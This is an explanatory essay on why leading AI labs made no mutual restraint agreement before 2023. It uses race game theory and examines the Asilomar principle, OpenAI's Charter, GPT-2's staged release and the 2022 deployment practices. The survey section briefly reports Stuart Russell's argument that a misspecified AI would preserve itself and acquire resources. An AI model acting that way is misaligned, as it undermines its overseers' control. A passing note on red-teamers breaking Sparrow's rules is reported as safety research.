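# Why no mutual restraint agreement among AI labs formed before 2023

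## What a restraint agreement is and what it needs

A restraint agreement is a commitment by two or more AI labs to limit or delay their work, or to take burdensome precautions, if the others do the same. "Lab" here means an organisation building the most capable general AI systems of its time. Between 2015 and the end of 2022, the leaders of several labs said that a careless race to advanced AI would be dangerous, yet no labs made such an agreement.

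There are six main possible explanations for the lack of an agreement. The danger may have looked too distant to justify restraint. The leaders may have preferred winning to joint caution. Labs that began as corrections to other labs may have distrusted one another. A lab had no good way to check a rival's precautions, and no outside body could bring the labs together or bind them. Antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, may also have deterred the labs. To judge between these explanations, it helps to know what an agreement requires.

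### The labs

Four labs matter for this period. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work that people do. In the 2023 announcement of Google DeepMind, Hassabis recalled that many people in 2010 thought AGI was decades away. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 but kept it separate from Google Brain, the deep learning team that Andrew Ng and Greg Corrado had started at Google in 2011. Google merged the two groups in April 2023.

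OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. Its backers committed $1 billion, of which it expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the first few years. The founders wanted a leading research institution that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest (OpenAI, 2015). Their research director, Ilya Sutskever, came from Google (Fortune, 2015). In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit partnership that capped investors' returns and left the non-profit's board in ultimate control (Reuters). That July, Microsoft invested $1 billion to support the building of AGI (OpenAI, 2019).

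Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, its former vice-president of safety and policy, founded Anthropic at the beginning of 2021. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* reported that at least nine other OpenAI employees joined them. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the first funding round, and Anthropic (2021) planned to spend the money on large-scale systems that are steerable, interpretable and robust. Anthropic raised another $580 million in a second round.

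### Four tests

A commitment counts as a restraint agreement if it is reciprocal, it specifies the conduct it covers, someone can check compliance, and a breach has a consequence. The definition has to be stricter than ordinary usage, in which almost any joint statement about safety could pass for an agreement.

A restraint agreement is reciprocal, whereas unilateral restraint is caution that one lab adopts without a promise from any rival. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, describes cooperation as companies developing AI responsibly on the understanding that others will do likewise. A promise that one lab makes alone is not an agreement, however sincere it is. One example is the clause in OpenAI's 2018 Charter about assisting a safety-conscious rival.

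An agreement also has to specify what labs will or won't do, because a promise to "act responsibly" gives a rival nothing definite to respond to. A promise to train no model above a stated size until an outside team has tested the previous one is specific enough. Askell and colleagues warn that an unclear agreement may leave no clear line between keeping it and breaking it. Even when the wording is clear, outsiders can't tell whether a lab is keeping the agreement if they can't see what it is doing, so there has to be some way to check compliance.

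A lab that breaks the agreement could face a fine, expulsion from a common body, or bad publicity, or the other labs could be released from their own promises. As evidence that consequences matter, Askell and colleagues cite two self-regulation schemes in American industry, Responsible Care in chemicals and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects nuclear plants. Observers generally rate INPO the more successful, possibly because a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can monitor it and impose meaningful sanctions.

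None of the four tests requires labs to stop competing. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the same research for general readers, equates cooperation with taking appropriate safety precautions. Two labs could agree on a set of tests to run before release and still compete for customers and researchers. A joint pause in training would also qualify, but it is an extreme form of restraint.

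### The two-lab game

Suppose two labs each choose whether to restrain themselves or race, without seeing the other's choice. Racing means developing or releasing systems faster, or with fewer precautions, than a lab would if its rivals were cautious. The table gives the payoff to one lab in each of the four outcomes.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab restrains | R = 10 | S = 0 |
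| Lab races | T = 8 | P = 4 |

The numbers are illustrative, and only their order and the relative size of the gaps between them affect the result. Both labs do best when both hold back, because they get the benefits of advanced AI at lower risk. A lab that races while its rival holds back gains a lead but ends up with a hastily built system. If both race, neither gains a lead and both carry the risk. A lab that holds back while its rival races does worst, because it loses ground and is still affected by whatever the rival builds. Game theorists call a game with this order of payoffs an assurance game, or stag hunt.

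Let p be the probability that the lab assigns to its rival's restraint. The expected value of restraint is pR + (1 − p)S, and the expected value of racing is pT + (1 − p)P. Restraint is the better choice when

p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S).

The left side is what the lab gains by matching a cautious rival, weighted by the chance that the rival is cautious. The right side is what it loses by being cautious alone, weighted by the chance that the rival races. Solving for p gives the trust threshold, the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which restraint is the lab's better choice:

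p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)) = 4 / (2 + 4) = 0.67.

A lab that sees a 60 per cent chance of its rival holding back should therefore race, even though it likes joint restraint best, because racing has an expected payoff of 6.4 and restraint only 6.0. If the chance is 80 per cent, the lab should hold back, since restraint then has an expected payoff of 8.0 and racing 7.2.

The game has two equilibria, one in which both labs restrain themselves and one in which both race. In each, neither lab gains by changing its choice alone. Which equilibrium they reach depends on what each expects the other to do, so good intentions do not guarantee restraint. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the same structure, which it calls a trust dilemma, to states that might race to build superintelligence.

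Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, model players who don't know whether their opponent is "normal", with preferences ordered as in an assurance game, or "bad", meaning that it takes the aggressive action whatever happens. They express their result as the highest probability of a bad opponent that a normal player can tolerate. With the payoffs above, that probability is one in three, or one minus the 0.67 threshold.

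Both labs have to be under that ceiling. If everyone knows lab A is well-meaning but A has serious doubts about lab B, then A races, and B races too because it knows of A's doubts. Even when both are under the ceiling, joint racing remains an equilibrium, since a lab that expects the other to race has no reason to hold back.

So p combines the lab's judgments about what its rival wants and what its rival expects. Suppose a lab is 80 per cent sure that its rival prefers joint restraint, and 80 per cent sure that a rival with that preference would be confident enough to act on it. Then p is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, just short of the threshold. Two labs can therefore end up racing even if both want restraint and each thinks the other probably wants it too.

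Some of this difficulty comes from assuming that neither lab sees the other's choice before making its own. If one lab moves first and its rival can see the move, a well-meaning rival will do the same, whether that is restraint or racing. The first mover then compares 10p with a certain 4, so restraint is the better choice once p exceeds 0.4. In the sequential version of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, however, the second player sometimes mistakes a peaceful act for an aggressive one. With the payoffs used here, a one-in-five chance of that mistake raises the first mover's threshold to 0.5, and a two-in-five chance removes the benefit of going first. A visible first step can therefore partly substitute for an agreement, but only if rivals see it correctly and can respond before the cautious lab has fallen far behind.

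### More than one rival

From 2021 there were four labs, so each had three rivals. Suppose any one of the three can spoil restraint by racing, and their choices are independent. If a lab assigns each rival the same probability of restraint, q, the chance that all three hold back is q³. A q of 0.67 is enough in a two-lab game, but with three rivals it gives only about a 0.30 chance that all of them hold back. To raise that chance to 0.67, q must be about 0.87.

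Independence is a strong assumption, because DeepMind and Google Brain had the same corporate parent and all the labs reacted to much the same news. If the three rivals always moved together, the requirement would fall back to 0.67. The assumption that a single racer would ruin the agreement is also pessimistic, since a lab far behind the leaders could cut corners without threatening their position. The figure of 0.87 is best read as showing how quickly the need for trust can grow with the number of parties.

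### When trust is not enough

Everything so far depends on R being higher than T. If T rises from 8 to 12, a lab would rather beat a cautious rival than share in joint restraint. Racing then gives it more whatever the rival does, 12 rather than 10 if the rival restrains and 4 rather than 0 if it races. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both labs still prefer joint restraint to joint racing, but no amount of trust makes restraint the better choice for either. The trust threshold rises as T approaches R and already reaches 1 when the two are equal.

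Better information about the rival may be enough for restraint in an assurance game such as the stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance by penalising the lab that races. Askell and colleagues observe that any adjustment that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but not the reverse. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum similarly distinguish cases where individual and collective interests diverge from cases where they converge, and they consider collective action generally easier in the second kind.

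The dilemma is less severe if labs face the same choice year after year, because a lab that cheats can expect retaliation later and so has less to gain. Askell and colleagues note that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may come to resemble a stag hunt for this reason. In a caveat that matters for AGI, they add that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round, with little opportunity to punish cheating afterwards.

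Which game the labs are in depends heavily on how dangerous racing is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates payoffs for a two-player race in which an unsafe player may lose everything in a disaster. Two safe players earn 59 each, and a safe player facing an unsafe one earns 5.4. If an unsafe player avoids disaster, it earns 121.6 against a safe opponent and 68 against another unsafe one. When the risk of disaster is below about 52 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both players to race. Between 52 and 92 per cent, joint racing and joint safety are both equilibria. Above 92 per cent, joint safety is the only equilibrium.

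With the same figures, the threshold formula gives a required trust of 0.68 when the risk is 60 per cent and only 0.19 when it is 80 per cent. When the risk is under 13 per cent, two racing players do better than two safe ones, so they have no reason to agree on restraint. These percentages come from a stylised game and do not estimate the real danger of AI. The game also assumes that only the player who took the risk bears the loss. If a catastrophe struck the cautious lab as well, S would be lower and the trust threshold higher.

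*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) does model a disaster that harms both firms. Two profit-maximising firms can change their speed of development at any time, while safety work advances at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm has outrun safety work, both firms face a risk of disaster, which can grow with the gap, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. The firms can avoid racing by pacing, which means deliberately slowing development without stopping it for good, in this case so that safety work can keep up. Here too the outcome has three ranges. At low risk, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate risk, either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium. At high risk, pacing is the only equilibrium.

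The model also gives a break-even condition for two firms that are level with each other and with safety work. If the disaster rate under racing is constant, pacing together is worth more to the firms than racing together when that rate exceeds the profit growth they give up by slowing down. For example, if profits would grow by 4 per cent a year with both firms racing, and safety work advances at half of top speed, pacing would reduce growth to 2 per cent. The break-even disaster rate is then the lost 2 per cent a year. This holds even if each firm cares only about itself, so commercial motives alone need not rule out restraint, though they do when the firms think the risk is low.

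### Five factors that favour agreement

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. Each corresponds to one quantity in the two-lab game. The examples in the table come from OpenAI's summary.

| Factor | Change in the game | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | Companies disclose what they invest in safety |
| Shared upside | R rises | Early safety norms prevent accidents and misuse |
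| Low exposure | S rises | EU rules require lead-free solder, so a rival that ignores them costs compliant firms little |
| Low advantage | T falls | A maker that departs from the USB standard sells an incompatible connector |
| Shared downside | P falls | After the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry created and funded INPO |

The last row counts a worse outcome from joint racing as favorable because, if joint racing is plainly terrible, a lab has less to lose by trying restraint and finding itself alone.

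A favourable two-point change in any one of the four base payoffs lowers the trust threshold from 0.67 to 0.50. Unfavourable changes of the same size differ in their effects. If S falls or P rises, the threshold rises to 0.75. If R falls or T rises, it rises to 1, and the game is no longer an assurance game. The weak point is the margin by which a lab prefers joint restraint to winning (R minus T). The numbers chosen here make that margin narrow, but with any numbers, once it is gone, no amount of trust makes restraint the better choice.

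The factors also affect one another. When the leaders are close together, cutting back slightly on safety may decide who is ahead, so T is higher. Each lab knows that its rival faces the same temptation, so p is lower. Changes in trust can also reinforce themselves, because a lab that visibly trusts its rival more or less gives the rival reason to do the same.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that this simple model leaves out a good deal. Companies can be cautious to different degrees, and they may neglect safety without deciding to. The analysis also assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage; if late entrants do just as well, companies have less reason to hurry. Askell and colleagues mostly treat companies as if profit were their only motive. They regard this as a worst case, not a realistic description, and worry that the assumption could be self-fulfilling. Another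 limitation is that the two-lab game treats each lab as a single decision-maker, though its founders, employees and investors may want different things.

### Where the six explanations enter the game

A lab that sees little urgency because it thinks disaster unlikely subtracts less for the danger of racing. It therefore puts a higher value on racing, whether the other labs hold back (T) or race too (P). If it values P above R, the payoff when all labs hold back, it sees no benefit in an agreement.

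If the leaders preferred winning to joint caution, T was higher than R and the labs were in a prisoner's dilemma. Distrust between the labs, by contrast, lowers p without changing the four payoffs, so labs that wanted joint restraint could still have raced.

If labs cannot check each other's precautions, p also falls, because a lab has little reason to rely on a promise it cannot verify. T also rises. Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms can hide new capabilities for longer, a firm that breaks away from pacing can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

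A convener is a body that brings the parties together and lets each know that the others have accepted a common text. The lack of one mainly affects the part of p that concerns the rival's expectations. If there is also no body that can impose a penalty, T stays high.

Antitrust law lowers R because an agreement exposes labs to legal risk. With the base payoffs, an expected legal cost of two points on joint restraint would reduce R to the level of T and raise the trust threshold to 1.

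## What the labs had agreed by the end of 2022

Four things come closest to a restraint agreement among AI labs before 2023: a principle against racing that researchers adopted at a conference in 2017, a promise in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, OpenAI's staged release of a language model in 2019, and a set of deployment practices that three companies published in 2022. None of them meets all four tests. Several labs also kept chatbots from the public until late 2022, so they may have reached an unwritten understanding.

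### The Asilomar race-avoidance principle

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, brought academics and industry researchers together at Asilomar in California, where they agreed on 23 principles. The fifth of these *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), "Race Avoidance", reads in full: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards."

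This wording is so general partly because of how the organisers arrived at it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they surveyed the attendees beforehand, had small groups revise the draft, and then polled everyone on each version of each principle. They kept only those that at least 90 per cent of participants supported. This method is good for finding what nearly everyone accepts, but it is unlikely to produce a commitment that restricts anyone much. A principle that required a specific test or a delay would have needed the same level of support, including from some of the people it would have slowed down.

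By the end of that month over 1,500 people had signed, according to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2017). FLI's count later passed 5,700. The signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Jeff Dean, then head of Google Brain, and Elon Musk, then co-chair of OpenAI. Leading figures at all three of the labs that existed in 2017 had therefore signed the same sentence about racing. But they signed as individuals, which did not commit their labs to anything, and no one's acceptance was conditional on anyone else's.

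The principle also fails the other tests. It mentions safety standards, but there were no agreed standards for advanced AI in 2017, so nobody could say what would count as cutting a corner. Another principle on the list, that AI systems should be safe and "verifiably so where applicable and feasible", is about the systems and offers no way to check whether a rival is keeping its commitments. The list also includes no penalties.

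Some commentators on the principle saw the difficulty at the time. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) quotes Susan Craw, an AI professor, who thought that cooperation would be hard to police except through people accepting the principle. It also quotes Musk: "If your competitor is racing toward AI and you don't, they will crush you." In the two-lab game, this amounts to claiming that S, the payoff to a lab that holds back alone, is very low. Someone who believes this can sincerely endorse the principle and keep racing until they have good reason to expect the others to stop.

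### The Charter's promise to assist a rival

The following year, OpenAI made a much more definite promise in its Charter. It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, but gave a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years as a typical trigger.

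Taken at face value, this is a striking offer, because it would mean giving up the race when winning seemed most valuable. But OpenAI left important terms open. The Charter defines AGI (highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work) but not "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious". It doesn't specify who would estimate the rival's chances, or with what information. "Assisting" could mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over staff and computers.

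The words "before we do" also limit the commitment. Suppose OpenAI put a rival's chance of building AGI within two years at 55 per cent and its own at 60 per cent. The rival would meet the suggested trigger but would not clearly be on course to finish first, so OpenAI could keep competing and still claim to have kept its promise. The clause is therefore weakest when two labs are almost level, which is probably when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

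The clause gives rivals that want OpenAI's help a reason to be careful, since OpenAI offered to assist only a safety-conscious project, but also a reason to hurry, because a careful lab that is far behind would get no help. No other lab is known to have made the same promise. If DeepMind had done so, both labs would have had less to fear from coming second.

The clause also required nothing of OpenAI in the short term. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) described it as a commitment about late-stage AGI development, and no lab claimed to have reached that stage between 2018 and 2022. Until then OpenAI meant to compete, and the Charter's next section opens by saying that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough.

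OpenAI attached no penalty to its 2018 promise to step aside for a rival, and only its own board could enforce it. A lab can also withdraw a one-sided promise without consulting anyone. OpenAI issued new principles in April 2026, and according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, they no longer mention stepping aside. The 2018 clause was still on OpenAI's website that June, so its status is unclear. Whether such a promise would be lawful depends on antitrust law.

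### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI also predicted in the Charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less, and within a year they did. *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI was worried about malicious uses, so it withheld the trained model and released a much smaller one. It called this decision an experiment in responsible disclosure.

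The experiment became a staged release. Over nearly nine months, OpenAI put out four versions, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and studied risks and benefits between releases. The largest came out in November 2019.

This restraint was unilateral, so it fails the test of reciprocity, and OpenAI faced no penalty for speeding up. But it does better than the Asilomar principle or the Charter on the other two tests, because the conduct was specific and anyone with an internet connection could check whether OpenAI had released a model of a given size. Two labs could easily have written a reciprocal version, in which each promised not to release a language model above a certain size until a fixed period had passed since the previous one.

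Critics doubted that the delay was worth much. The digital-rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had listed general risks without rigorously assessing them, and that withholding the model kept independent researchers from studying those risks. It argued that powerful actors could recreate the model anyway, and pointed out that Google had released the language model BERT in full less than six months earlier.

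The last two objections are about other developers. Withholding a model gains time only if nobody else releases an equivalent. In August 2019 two Brown University graduates published their own replication of the largest GPT-2, so for about the last ten weeks that OpenAI withheld its model, people could download a similar one elsewhere. In October Google released T5, a family of language models, without staging the release. The largest T5 model had 11 billion parameters, about seven times as many as GPT-2.

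The labs later became less open. In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an API, an interface that lets customers send text to a model running on the company's computers. This let OpenAI cut off abusive users, but it also let the company charge for the model and stop competitors from copying it. The trend away from open release is therefore weak evidence that other labs had adopted the reasoning behind GPT-2's release.

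### The joint deployment practices of 2022

Apart from the general aims of the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed forum, the closest thing to a joint commitment by companies was a set of practices that OpenAI published on 2 June 2022 with Cohere and AI21 Labs, two smaller companies that sell access to language models. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) described the practices as "preliminary" and applicable to any organisation that develops or deploys such models.

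Cohere, OpenAI, and AI21 Labs' *Joint Recommendation for Language Model Deployment* (2022) groups its recommendations under three headings: prohibiting misuse, mitigating unintentional harm, and collaborating with stakeholders. Some are fairly concrete, such as that providers should publish and enforce usage guidelines and evaluate their models for known weaknesses. The recommendations about people who review model outputs include letting them opt out of a given task.

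This passes part of the first test, because rivals had agreed on a common text. But none of the three companies made its own conduct depend on what the other two did, and they presented the practices as recommendations, not promises. They did not say how anyone would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored the practices. AI21 Labs' *Best practices for deploying language models* adds that the companies based the principles on their experience of providing models through an API and expected the recommendations to change significantly.

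If the companies were mostly writing down practices they had already found sensible, following them would have required little restraint. The practices also concern how to deploy a model, so a company could follow all of them while training larger models as fast as it could.

Another limitation was that, of the three parties, only OpenAI was among the labs building the most capable systems. *Best Practices for Deploying Language Models* (2022), Machine Learning Times' copy of Cohere's announcement, includes the companies' invitation to others to get in touch. Anthropic and Google's cloud business supplied statements of support for the launch but did not become parties to the text. Their support is useful evidence that the labs had no strong objection to a common set of practices, but not much evidence that they would have accepted a binding one.

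| Instrument | Reciprocal? | Specific conduct? | Checkable? | Consequence for breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar race-avoidance principle (2017) | Partly: it calls for cooperation, but individuals signed it | No | No | No |
| OpenAI Charter's assist clause (2018) | No | Partly: it has a typical trigger, but key terms are undefined | No | No |
| GPT-2's staged release (2019) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
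| Joint deployment practices (2022) | Partly: a common text, but no conditional promises | Partly: some concrete recommendations | Mostly not | No |

No row in the table lists a penalty, but a penalty makes little sense until there is a definite promise to break, and only the GPT-2 release involved conduct definite enough for that. The table also shows that OpenAI could state a precise limit on its own releases and that competitors could agree on a text, but no competitors agreed on a text that set a precise limit.

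### Models that the labs kept back

Although these texts required little of anyone, some labs did hold back products they had already built. Google presented LaMDA, a conversational model, in May 2021, but by the autumn of 2022 it had let the public try only a few restricted demonstrations. DeepMind described a chatbot called Sparrow in September 2022 and treated it as a research project, not a product. Anthropic has said that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it publicly.

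A LessWrong book review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, concludes that AI companies at the time seemed fairly cautious about releasing new models. If so, the labs were already doing some of what a restraint agreement would have required. But their reasons matter, because a lab that is cautious for its own benefit will stop being cautious when the benefit disappears.

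Google had strong commercial reasons to be cautious about releasing a chatbot, whether or not it was concerned about a race to AGI. People relied on its search engine for correct answers, and chatbots of that period often made things up. In December 2022 Jeff Dean told Google staff that the company had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because of the risk to its reputation. A chatbot that answered questions directly might also have drawn users away from the search pages on which Google sold advertising.

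DeepMind's safety and commercial motives are hard to separate, because making a chatbot safer in 2022 was largely the same work as making it fit for sale. DeepMind's researchers found that people who tried to make the chatbot Sparrow break its rules succeeded 8 per cent of the time. This was a safety problem, since the rules covered things such as threats and medical advice, but it was also a defect that would embarrass any company selling the product.

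Anthropic's explanation is the most clearly about racing. It said it wanted to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, so as not to speed up the field, and that it began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. Its restraint therefore depended on what other companies had released, much as it might under an agreement, but no company had promised anything. This account also calls for some scepticism, because Anthropic published it in March 2023, the month it released Claude, and a young company might have had other reasons to wait, such as a lack of staff or computing power for a consumer product.

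### Was there a tacit understanding?

Labs that were all holding back would have had a tacit understanding only if each did so partly because it expected the others to, and was ready to stop holding back if they stopped. The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 is the best available test of whether the labs had such an understanding.

According to a review of Mallaby's book, OpenAI abandoned its earlier caution and released ChatGPT rather hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. This account is second-hand and should carry only moderate weight.

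If this account is right, it fits the assurance game well. The rumour would have pushed OpenAI's trust in Anthropic's restraint below the threshold for holding back, so a mistaken belief would have been enough to end OpenAI's caution while Anthropic was still waiting.

Ordinary competition could also explain this behaviour. A company that wants to be first to market will hurry when it hears that a rival is about to launch. To tell the two explanations apart, one would need to know what OpenAI would have done if it had been certain that Anthropic would wait. The indirect evidence is that OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since 2020 and finished training a stronger model, GPT-4, in August 2022. It would probably have offered the public something like ChatGPT before long anyway, so the rumour may have affected the timing of the release more than the decision to release.

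Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. There is little reason to think that Google's models had become much safer in the few months since ChatGPT's release. But OpenAI had shown that very large numbers of people would use a flawed chatbot, which gave Google more to lose by waiting and probably made it less embarrassing to release something imperfect. Mallaby, as quoted in the book review, concludes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled."

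Five months after the release, Hassabis told Mallaby that "this is wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn. He was describing rivals moving into Google's territory. If the labs had had an understanding, one of them might have complained that OpenAI had broken its word, but no lab is known to have done so.

The labs' caution in 2021 and 2022 looks more like several separate decisions than a tacit agreement. At least for Google, holding back seems to have been the better choice whatever its rivals were planning, as long as none of them had a popular chatbot. A company in that position needs no agreement to hold back, and its restraint is little evidence of whether it would keep one. Anthropic is the most likely exception, but a tacit agreement would require more than one lab to adjust to its rivals.

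The public record cannot rule out a private agreement. The leaders of the labs knew one another, and most of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, so they had many opportunities to exchange informal assurances. The lack of documents is only weak evidence against such an agreement, because companies have a legal reason not to put one in writing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists output restrictions among the antitrust concerns that cooperation between labs can raise. DeepMind and Google Brain could have coordinated their releases through their common parent, but that would have been company management, not an agreement between rivals. An understanding between OpenAI and Anthropic would have mattered most in November 2022, but the story of the false rumour counts against it, since with such an understanding one company could have asked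 the other whether the rumour was true.

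## Low perceived urgency

If joint racing seems nearly harmless for now, labs have little to gain from an agreement that takes time and limits their freedom. In the two-lab game, a milder view of the danger raises P, the payoff when both labs race. With the base payoffs, each lab gains six points by moving from joint racing to joint restraint. If P rises from 4 to 7, that gain falls to three points, and the trust threshold rises from 0.67 to 7 / (2 + 7) = 0.78. If negotiating and monitoring an agreement then reduced each lab's payoff by three points, neither lab would be better off than under joint racing.

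Waiting also looks sensible when the danger is distant. A lab that expects trouble around 2050 can compete in 2018 and put off negotiating until 2040, when everyone should know more about which systems need restraint. Its leaders can sincerely say that a race would be disastrous and still see no reason to sign an agreement yet.

The terms are also hard to specify when people can only guess what the dangerous system will be. This can stop even those who take the risk seriously from seeking an agreement, because they don't know what to ask their rivals to give up.

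### What machine learning researchers expected

The best evidence of opinion in the field comes from two surveys of researchers who had published at NeurIPS (then called NIPS) or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first, from May and June 2016. Respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance within nine years and 50 per cent within 45.

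The research group AI Impacts repeated most of the questions in the summer of 2022. The table uses figures from its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and from the earlier paper.

| | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses (response rate) | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) |
| Year by which the combined forecast reaches 50% | 2061 | 2059 |
| Median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% |
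| Mean probability of such an outcome | 9% | 14% |
| Want society to give AI safety research higher priority | 49% | 69% |
| Think Russell's problem less valuable to work on now than other AI problems | 63% | 40% |

The last row refers to an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a capable system with a slightly wrong objective would try to preserve itself and acquire resources, and could do great harm while pursuing exactly what its designers had specified. In 2016, 70 per cent of respondents thought this was at least a moderately important problem, but 63 per cent thought it less valuable to work on at that time than other problems in the field. Many researchers evidently accepted the danger but did not consider it urgent. By 2022 fewer thought it could wait, although the median date had moved by only two years.

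Respondents disagreed more than these medians suggest. In 2022, 48 per cent of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance, while 25 per cent put the chance at zero. The dates also depended on how the question was framed. When Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could take over every occupation, a logically similar question, the 50 per cent point was 122 years away instead of 45.

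Still, a company that accepted the typical answers would have had little commercial reason to slow down. Spread evenly over 45 years, a 5 per cent chance of disaster is about 0.1 per cent a year. In the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms gain by pacing only if racing carries a disaster risk of more than 2 per cent a year. The 0.1 per cent figure also overstates the immediate risk, because respondents were judging the effects of machines that did not yet exist.

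The surveys are better evidence of the views of the people the labs hired than of the people who ran the labs. Only 21 per cent of the 2016 respondents worked in industry, and very few can have had the authority to commit a lab to anything.

### No agreed dangerous step

Language models turned out to be the main route to more general systems, but DeepMind's founders had doubted they would be. Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) quotes DeepMind's founding business plan, which listed among "mistaken yet highly influential hypotheses" the idea that language is intelligence expressed.

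Hassabis gave Mallaby two reasons for his doubts. The first was the grounding problem. A system that has only read about weight has never picked anything up, so it seemed unlikely to understand what the word refers to. He now thinks language carries more of this understanding than he had assumed, partly because the people who give feedback on a model's answers have experienced the world themselves. The second reason was the variety of human behaviour. He would once have guessed that describing it took something like 10⁵⁰ bits, but the roughly fourteen trillion words on the internet seem to cover most of it.

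Hassabis said this after ChatGPT's success, so he may be misremembering his earlier views. But the business plan dates from DeepMind's founding, and the company's later choices fit his account. Around 2019, DeepMind underestimated the gains from making models larger and fell behind for a while, according to the *Book review* of Mallaby's history. Semafor's *Demis Hassabis on what's next after his Nobel Prize* describes a bet that text alone would not be the faster route, which led to a slower start.

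Many researchers outside DeepMind also missed the importance of language models. After OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, the essay *Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) noted "remarkably little interest from researchers".

Differing expectations about which research would matter most would have complicated even a simple agreement. Suppose OpenAI had proposed in 2019 that it and DeepMind both stage their releases of language models, as OpenAI was doing with GPT-2. DeepMind would have given up little by accepting, since it expected the important advances to come from elsewhere, such as agents that learn in simulated worlds. OpenAI would have restricted its main line of work in return for DeepMind's promise to restrict a sideline. To make the exchange equal, the labs would have had to limit several kinds of research, including some that later proved harmless.

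The labs were uncertain which step in AI development would be dangerous, which made an agreement harder to write. They could have avoided part of this problem by limiting something every approach needed, such as the computing power used in a single training run, or by agreeing on a procedure, such as outside testing of each lab's most capable system. The uncertainty therefore doesn't explain why nobody seems to have attempted a general agreement.

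### Founders who thought AGI might be close

Some founders expected AGI much sooner than the surveyed researchers did. On 19 February 2016, in an email later made public through his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk told OpenAI's other leaders that DeepMind's chance of "creating a deep mind" was rising every year. He thought it might not pass 50 per cent within two to three years but would probably pass 10 per cent. A few months later, the surveyed researchers put the chance of anyone developing high-level machine intelligence within nine years at 10 per cent. Musk didn't define a "deep mind", so the two estimates may not be quite comparable, but he was clearly more worried about the near future than most of the field.

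Sutskever replied the same day that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing. By July 2017 he was more specific and perhaps more optimistic. In a memo to Musk and Greg Brockman, another co-founder of OpenAI, he argued that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. Researchers lose track of their ideas if an experiment takes longer, so the speed of their hardware limits what they can discover. He expected deep learning hardware to become ten times faster every year for the next four to five years.

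On this reasoning, in as little as four years an overnight experiment might use enough computing power to give "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", if someone had the right algorithm. Sutskever allowed another two to four years to find the algorithm, so his most optimistic dates fell between 2023 and 2025, more than three decades before the survey's median.

The memo was also a request for resources, which gave Sutskever a reason to make AGI sound close. Some of its other forecasts were badly wrong, including one that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. But he and Brockman used similar reasoning when they weren't asking for hardware. In September 2017 they told Musk and Altman that AI experts dismissed safety because those experts didn't really believe they would build AGI. Two of OpenAI's founders were already using low urgency to explain why other people dismissed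 safety, and they did not think it applied to themselves.

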